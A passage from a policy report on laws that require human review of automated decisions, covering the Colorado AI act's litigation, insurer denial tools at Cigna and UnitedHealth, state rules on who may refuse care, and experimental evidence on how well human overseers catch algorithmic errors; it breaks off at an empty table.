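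The complaint about timing is fair about the details, because an employer could not design a 10-day confirmation process or write a compliant disclosure before it knew the rules. But employers had known since May that they would need a trained reviewer with authority to reverse decisions, and Colorado had planned for some form of human review since 2024. The missing cost analysis is a better argument for delay, although without it businesses also have no figures to show that the reviews would be expensive.

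### The xAI case and the federal challenge

For now, a court order in xAI's case may matter more than the 60-day period. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports that Weiser agreed on 27 April 2026 to a stay of enforcement, while the compliance company KPA says a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that day. Both could be partly right, because courts often turn the parties' agreement into an order.

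The order's current scope is less clear. xAI sued over the 2024 law, and KPA writes that the new act supersedes the immediate practical effect of the litigation. Mills and Staney, writing months later, both treat enforcement of the new act as suspended, and Staney writes that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. An order about the 2024 law could affect the new act, which may be because the new act replaced that law in the same part of Colorado's statutes.

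The federal government also opposes such laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and make states with those laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results.

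An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so employers in Colorado have to comply with the act unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. The order's main criticism, that Colorado's law could force models to produce false results, fits the new act poorly. The legislature has removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and having somebody reread an application does not require a model to produce anything false. Companies might still argue that the compulsory disclosures violate their freedom of speech or that the act burdens trade between states.

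The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 even if the pause is still in place, and the applicant can ask for her review from then on. An employer that refuses her request would risk enforcement if the court rules against xAI and a later attorney general pursues old violations.

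## Decisions that the law reserves to a human

A right to review does nothing for people who never ask for one. Some laws therefore require a person before the refusal goes out: software may advise, and may often approve, but only a qualified human may refuse. In effect, they make human intervention compulsory in every refusal, even if the person affected has no idea that software was involved. (The EU's two-person check on face-recognition matches applies a similar idea to a different kind of decision.)

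The main examples come from American health insurance, where insurers refuse to pay for treatment they do not consider "medically necessary". PBS reports that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed only about 0.2 per cent of them. Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. These plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). More than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, but about 2.8 million denials went unchallenged.

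### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Many states already required an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing former employees, that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna's system, PXDX, had marked those claims for refusal because they did not match its list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which the company would pay for them.

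Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX sped up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care.

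The PXDX system made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay them, because processing a refusal properly could cost a few hundred dollars. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Properly reviewing each file could easily have cost more than $135. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal.

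Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. The Hospitalist reports that other patients have sued Cigna in a federal court in California, alleging that it failed to review claims individually. Potter lists that case as still pending in late September 2026.

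### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute at UnitedHealth is over whether software made the coverage decisions. Its subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with records of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

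According to internal documents that Potter cites, naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. A clinician working to such a target may have the authority to depart from the prediction but also good reason not to do so.

The lawsuit, which Lokken's estate and others filed in November 2023, is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appeals succeeded, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, if 10,000 patients were refused, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. That would be strong evidence of error in the 20 appealed refusals but almost no evidence about the other 9,980, because people with strong cases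 may be more likely to appeal.

UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions, which in effect reserved them to humans by contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but the judge let them sue over that promise. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

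In the same order, dated 9 March, a magistrate judge required the company to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care, and what its internal AI review board did. It does not have to disclose the source code. Records of staff incentives may well be more useful than the code for finding out who really decided.

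The case is still far from trial. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip because on 1 September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

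### Who may refuse care in California

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, Senate Bill 1120, took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. Under the State of California's *California SB 1120* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The act sets no minimum review time, but signing files without opening them would not meet this standard.

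Under the act, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use it to assess requests, but the software must consider the patient's own records and must not rely solely on group data. A prediction based only on how long six million other people stayed in rehabilitation would not meet this requirement. Regulators may inspect the tool, and insurers must periodically review its results. The act also requires that the tool not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to a patient, although no insurer could guarantee this.

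The word "modify" matters because insurers often refuse care by approving less of it. If a doctor asks for 30 days of rehabilitation and software approves 19, it has refused 11 days. "Delay" is harder to apply. Software that approves simple requests at once and sends the rest to a physician makes some patients wait longer, but the act can hardly forbid this because it requires a professional to decide those cases. Instead, it requires decisions by a deadline, normally five business days for care that is planned or under way, and 72 hours when the patient's health is in serious danger.

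The act is less clear about approvals. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a licensed professional, which could include a decision to approve. But the same sentence refers to the rule on denials, and another provision implies that ordinary staff may approve requests. The better reading is that software may also approve requests.

When an insurer refuses care, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. This modest rule is useful because it lets the doctor call to discuss the refusal, and a professional who had signed 60,000 refusals in a month would find it hard to discuss any of them.

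### Versions in five other states

Other state legislatures have set different limits. The Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025), the official record of House Bill 820, lists an effective date of 1 October 2025. The codified text on Counsel Stack bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care in almost the same terms as California's law. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) requires a physician to make adverse decisions on prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of treatment in advance. The Texas Legislature's Senate Bill 815 prohibits certain uses of software, while the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) regulates only the doctor and doesn't mention AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) covers health insurers, most of which fall outside the state's general act on automated decisions.

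| Law | Who must decide on a refusal | Limit on software | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | May not deny, delay or modify care | 1 January 2025 |
| Maryland HB 820 | A health professional, under existing rules | May not deny, delay or modify care | 1 October 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | A physician or other qualified reviewer, under existing rules | May not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" | 1 September 2025, for plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026 |
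| Nebraska LB 77 | A physician, or a clinical peer if the request did not come from a physician | May not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care | 1 January 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director, who must review each denial individually | None specific to software | After 30 June 2026 |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | A licensed clinician or other competent regulated professional | May not be the sole ground for a denial without that person's review and approval | 1 January 2027 |

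Texas appears strictest, but its act doesn't make clear when software has partly made a decision. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred software from suggesting, recommending or in any way assisting with a refusal. The final act bars it only from making the decision, "wholly or partly". If a physician nearly always follows the software's recommendation, a patient could argue that the software partly made the decision. The insurer could reply that the legislature deleted the word "recommend".

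Arizona's law may do the most to address batch signing. It requires a medical director to exercise "independent medical judgment" on each denial and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A new rule that a doctor must sign would have added nothing because, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the bill, the state already required a medical director to issue certain denials in writing. The legislature dropped a clause from an earlier version that would have banned AI from denying claims.

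Leaving out AI has another advantage. PXDX was a list that people had written, and it may not count as AI under definitions that require a system to infer something from data. California's and Maryland's laws avoid this problem by covering any "algorithm, or other software tool". Colorado's act covers only AI systems, so an insurer could argue that it does not apply to the kind of software that caused the scandal. Its restriction also applies only to a "denial of coverage", and an insurer might claim that covering 19 days out of 30 is an approval.

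Of the six, only Nebraska expressly addresses pay. It bars insurers from paying review companies according to how much they deny, and from rewarding or penalising individual reviewers for the number of denials they issue or uphold. The other five do not expressly prohibit these incentives, which could compromise a reviewer's independent judgement.

Many patients fall outside all six laws. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers insured through a job. It also displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so a law like California's would probably not have helped Gene Lokken. Separately, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a physician or other suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage plan's medical refusals before the plan issues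 them.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

CMS also reserves refusals to clinicians in its own Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model introduces prior authorisation to selected services in the government's traditional Medicare programme, which had required it for very few. These services include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Technology companies assess the requests with the help of AI, but CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision that a request does not qualify for payment.

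The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. CMS adjusts their payments for quality and lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like, which reduces the incentive to refuse good requests. Even so, the clinician who must approve each refusal works for a company that gains from it. Nebraska's law is meant to prevent this kind of conflict of interest, although paying for savings is not quite the same as paying for each denial.

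### Why refusals and not approvals

Legislators' usual justification for these laws, that software understands too little, explains the rule poorly. Colorado's act declares that AI systems "cannot comprehend the full breadth and depth of the human experience", and the California State Senate quotes supporters of California's bill who stressed a physician's expertise and compassion. But software that understands too little to refuse treatment presumably also understands too little to approve it, and an insurer's doctor who has never met the patient doesn't know much about her grief or hope either.

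A better explanation is that the patient's own doctor, who is qualified to judge, has already asked for the treatment. Approval by software leaves the doctor's judgement in place, but a refusal overrules it, so it seems reasonable to require another clinician to make that decision.

Insurers also have a reason to look for wrong approvals without any law, because those mistakes cost them money. A wrong refusal saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals, which she probably will not. Compulsory review makes refusals more expensive, and an insurer may then decide, as Cigna once did, that small bills are not worth contesting. Critics could object that everyone's premiums will pay for some useless tests as a result. They will, but legislators have in effect preferred that expense to the harm of wrongful refusals.

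Finally, the rule saves clinicians' time by reserving only denials for them. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023, of which 3.2 million (about 6 per cent) were denials.

A rule that reserves only refusals to a human works poorly when people compete for a limited number of places. An insurer can approve one patient's scan without refusing another's, but an employer that lets software choose 50 of 1,000 applicants for interview has thereby rejected the other 950, even if a recruiter must formally approve each rejection. In hiring, the rule would either have little effect or require someone to read every application.

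Wrong approvals can also do serious harm. Unnecessary knee surgery exposes the patient to an anaesthetic and the risk of infection, and the insurer does not always pay for it. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that six employers are suing UnitedHealth for improperly approving claims under health plans that the employers fund themselves. UnitedHealth administers those plans but does not pay the claims from its own money, so it has less reason to catch wrong approvals. A rule that only a human may refuse a claim would not have protected the employers, whether software or staff approved the claims.

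### Public benefits and dismissals

New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), as signed in December 2024, covered both approvals and refusals. It barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits, or in ways that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without continued "meaningful human review". Read strictly, this could have required officials to review harmless approvals that had been automatic. The legislature amended the act within months, shifting its emphasis to a public inventory of such systems and the protection of state employees' jobs, so the 2024 wording is a poor guide to current law.

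A rule about adverse decisions suits dismissal better, because a worker can keep her job without taking anyone else's. California's Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied primarily on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to examine its output along with other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file and her managers' evaluations.

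Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about harm to workers, but objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools and did not address specific misuses. He also pointed to the state's new privacy regulations on automated decisions. So he objected mainly to the duty to notify workers, and offered little argument against having a person decide on dismissals. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 947, which also sought to stop employers from leaving discipline and dismissal to software alone.

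### Utah's acne prescriptions

In prescribing, the dangerous decision is approval, rather than denial as with insurers. A state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

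A patient whom the system wrongly turns away loses some time but can still see a doctor. If it wrongly prescribes, she may use a cream that irritates her skin or, with some acne treatments, one she should avoid during pregnancy. When an insurer approves a claim, a doctor has already requested the treatment, but here no doctor has, so it makes sense that Utah began by reserving prescriptions to a physician.

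One hundred patients may be too few to justify ending that stage. If the system prescribed wrongly for one patient in 100, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 100 prescriptions was wrong. The next 400 patients provide much better evidence, but a physician who finds a mistake among them may find it after the patient has started using the cream.

The weekly sample is a weaker check on individual prescriptions. Suppose the system eventually issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, 10 of them wrong, and a physician checks 50. She has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake in a given week and an 87 per cent chance within four weeks, by which time 40 patients will have received a wrong prescription.

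This may be acceptable for acne creams, particularly because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and some patients would otherwise wait a long time for an appointment. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but a doctor has normally chosen the drug originally. If the first dose of a new drug could seriously injure someone, a check weeks later would be too late, so a physician would need to keep approving each prescription.

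## Whether human overseers catch the machine's mistakes

A weekly sample of prescriptions protects patients only if the physician recognises a wrong prescription when she reads it. Legislators assume much the same whenever they rely on people to correct a machine's errors. The argument has three premises:

- Overseers notice when an output is wrong.
- They override the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone.
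- They have enough time and freedom to do so.

If all three premises are true, a person and a tool together should make fewer mistakes than the tool alone. Researchers have tested the premises on recruiters, bail judges, police officers and paid volunteers, and each fails often enough that legislators should not take it for granted.

### When overrides reduce errors

Consider a decision with two possible outcomes, such as inviting an applicant or rejecting her. Suppose a tool gets a share e of cases wrong. An overseer corrects a share c of those errors, but also spoils a share w of the right answers by overriding them. The errors that remain are the ones she missed and the ones she introduced, so the final error rate is:

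e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without her, the error rate would be e. Her work therefore reduces errors only if:

c/w > (1 − e)/e

Suppose the tool decides 1,000 applications and gets 8 per cent of them wrong, which makes 80 errors and 920 right answers. A recruiter who corrects 30 per cent of the errors fixes 24. If she also overturns 3 per cent of the right answers, she adds about 28 new errors, and the total rises from 80 to about 84. The total rises because the right answers outnumber the wrong ones by 11.5 to 1, while she is only ten times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

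The more accurate the tool, the better the recruiter must be at telling wrong answers from right ones for her overrides to do more good than harm. If the tool is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, she must be 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but if it is wrong in 2 per cent, she must be 49 times as likely. An overseer who was useful could therefore start to do harm after the vendor improves the software, even if she works exactly as before.

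The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, and many people would disagree. If the recruiter's 24 corrections all reinstate good applicants and her 28 new errors lead only to wasted interviews, the employer may well think her review worthwhile. Laws that require a human decision only for refusals rely on a similar judgement.

Review also takes time. At 30 seconds per case, checking 1,000 applications takes just over eight hours and, in this example, adds four errors. At ten minutes per case, it takes 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. Suppose that with the extra time she corrects 60 per cent of the errors and spoils only 2 per cent of the right answers. The errors then fall to about 50, and each error avoided takes more than five hours of review. A hospital might gladly accept that for cancer scans, while an employer would probably rather spend the money on a better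 tool.

### Noticing that an output is wrong

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, leads people to overlook problems because the machine did not flag them, or to act on its wrong advice despite evidence against it. Researchers documented both mistakes in aviation and similar work long before language models existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

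The effort of correcting a mistake also affects whether people flag it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who did not have to. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference.

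Participants' attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, was the best predictor of their performance. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. An employer might therefore get better oversight by choosing different overseers than by paying the same ones more. It should also be cautious about making recruiters justify their decision whenever they depart from a score but not when they agree with it. However, each figure in this experiment was plainly right or wrong and participants could look it up in a table, whereas a recruiter usually has nothing so definite to check a score against.

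Hiring experiments suggest that people can be very compliant with a machine's recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 paper on recruitment, describes one by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated language models that preferred applicants of certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. That was the highest rate, so in some conditions human review removed very little of the bias.

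Some groups seem to handle advice better than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a hypothetical task of identifying military targets. The cadets answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries who did the same task, the cadets more closely matched their trust in the algorithm to how much its advice deserved.

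Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' better results, though they cannot prove it. All the participants had also settled on an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a recruiter who sees a score of 41 before opening the application has no earlier opinion to compare it with.

### Choosing which outputs to override

An overseer who often disagrees with the machine may still disagree in the wrong cases. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 other people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained software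 to predict how well each person had done. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, while a "fair" version ignored both.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from one of the two versions of the software or with no advice. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Even when the software clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, not much more often than chance. They followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, although the researchers had told them which kind they were getting.

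The advice still affected the professionals' choices. Without software, they slightly favoured women. The fair version removed that preference, and the generic version led them to discriminate against women. With either version, their own preferences about applicants influenced their choices as much as they did without software. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This finding is awkward for the Commission, whose proposal for the AI Act relied on human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights.

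These professionals did not separate good advice from bad, as the formula requires. They also did not blindly obey the machine, although most would have earned more if they had, since following either version paid better than their own choices.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, describe a more specific pattern they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it matches a stereotype. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not reappear when the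 researchers tested Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits affair. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a mock system for predicting crime and found that they trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Such officers may well reject a faulty recommendation that looks odd to them, but they will also reject a correct one that challenges a prejudice. A fair tool therefore cannot be expected to correct its user's bias.

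### What bail judges did with their discretion

Experiments with invented cases do not show how professionals behave when real people's liberty is at stake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city. A tool scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

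The researchers could not judge those overrides directly, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers could use what those defendants did to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

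They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores instead. This avoids penalising a judge merely for being more lenient than the tool.

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's ranking would have, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges could have improved their results by overriding the tool at random.

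The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, shows their release rates falling by about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups were similar in age, experience and politics, though fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

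Bail suits such a comparison unusually well because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In most decisions about people, an override that makes a prediction worse may serve some other legitimate purpose. The study also counts new arrests as misconduct, and arrests depend partly on where the police look. But Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse employees.

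The most encouraging case comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool helps staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

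The hotline staff knew the caller's allegations, and the best bail judges also drew on relevant facts that the tool did not consider. People seem to add most when they know something the tool does not and understand how much it matters. A recruiter who reads the same CV the software scored may have little to add, but one who calls a referee may learn that the tool has the wrong dates. Legislators who want overseers to correct errors should therefore care as much about what overseers can find out as about whether they can override the tool.

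### Time and the freedom to disagree

The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggest that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on a tool. In an extreme case, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal and did not open the files, so they could not have noticed errors in them.

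Freedom is harder to assess, because an overseer may be formally free to disagree but still face consequences for doing so. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges face, since a judge who followed the tool can point to its advice if a released defendant commits a crime.

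The same reasoning would make a recruiter cautious about overriding a low score. If she invites the applicant who scored 41 and the hire turns out badly, her manager may ask why she ignored the software, but if she rejects a good applicant, nobody will know. Some of the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when they conflicted with the professionals' own view of fairness.

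Holding overseers to account might help them catch mistakes. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithms and responsibility in organisations, people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and consider more information. But pressure can also make them defensive. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Voters notice a released defendant who commits a crime far more readily than a detained one who would have behaved well, so this kind of accountability encouraged judges to protect themselves.

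An employer would do better to ask its recruiters how they reached a decision than to blame them for the occasional bad hire. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when managers measure staff by the number of cases they process, overriding a system should not harm their careers. A recruiter with a daily quota will find it hard to justify spending ten minutes on one doubtful score, even if she has the formal authority to override it.

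### Green's critique of human oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks such evidence undermines much of the law on government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

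One of the two flaws Green finds in these policies is that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. An official can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a superficial check. Discretion to override recommendations does not help if people override the wrong ones. Requiring meaningful involvement is better, but explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

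The other flaw is that the promise of oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable. Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing defendants. It had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the tool is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

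Oversight also creates a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the decision absorbs the blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives should have checked the match, but someone more senior had given them such an unreliable tool.

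Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before a government agency uses an algorithm in important decisions, it would have to justify doing so in writing. The agency would first ask whether to use the algorithm for this purpose at all, since some uses may violate basic rights no matter how accurate the algorithm is. It would then consider how much the decisions depend on individual judgement and how thoroughly the algorithm has been tested. If the decisions require little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, it could make most of them. If they require a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it. In cases between these, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

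If a person is to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that people can do this job. Researchers would test the arrangement on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency would publish its report, which the public or an elected body would have to approve before the agency could start using the algorithm. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring what its overseers do.

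Since Green wrote, California and Colorado have defined human involvement and human review in more detail than the policies he surveyed did. Their definitions cover a reviewer's knowledge, authority and attention to evidence, but not how many errors reviewers catch, so his central complaint still applies to them.

His proposal has weaknesses too. In doubtful cases it falls back on people deciding alone, without requiring evidence that they decide well, although Green accepts that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants. An agency could therefore keep a bad manual process without showing that it works. A fairer rule would require agencies to compare people alone, the tool alone and the two together, as researchers do when testing for complementarity. Elected bodies may also approve popular tools that harm unpopular people. The proposal covers only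 governments, so a regulator would have to take over the approval role for private tools such as an employer's hiring software.

### Ways to improve oversight

Critics of Green could reply that he has mostly shown the failure of badly designed oversight. He concedes that some improvement is likely and that it is unclear how much is possible.

The best-supported remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, notes in its review of the research that this reduces over-reliance. But it takes up the time the software was meant to save. An employer could limit the extra time by having the reviewer assess a random tenth of applications first and then compare her decisions with the scores. That would not correct errors in the other nine tenths, but it could reveal a pattern worth fixing.

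Explanations have more mixed results. The same review reports that they can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task without the tool. For example, "The tool read the graduation year as 2003" is useful to a recruiter because she can check it against the diploma, but "Communication skills: low" gives her nothing to check and may only make the score more persuasive.

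Language models can produce such explanations fluently for any answer, right or wrong. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into questions for developers and employers, including some about safeguards. An interface might reveal information in stages, or offer alternative outputs instead of a single prediction. More than one person might oversee each case, although a second overseer could double the hours. The questions also cover whether overseers can correct ordinary mistakes, such as a misread CV, and whether their disagreements lead to changes in the system.

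An employer could instead have a second AI system check the first in seconds. But *Trusting the Tool* investigates whether language models also rely too much on software tools' assurances, and tests some of the same remedies on them, including having them commit to an answer first. The employer would need to measure the AI overseer's c and w, as it would a recruiter's.

Training probably helps, particularly if it includes cases that the trainers know to be wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. Overseers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no such feedback, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Without feedback or guidance, a recruiter could repeat the same mistake for years without realising it.

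Even so, better oversight would not answer all of Green's objections. He quotes a description of overseeing automation as "an impossible task", because organisations install a system that outperforms people and then ask them to spot its failures. And if a tool should not exist because, for instance, it enables unjust surveillance, excellent oversight only makes it run more smoothly.

### How to measure whether review is real

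Regulators and managers often look first at how frequently people override a system. According to Green, decisions may count as solely automated under EU and UK data protection guidance if people agree with an algorithm too often. A recruiter who never departs from the score deserves a closer look, but the override rate alone does not show whether her review is real, as the example with 1,000 applications and 80 errors shows.

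| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
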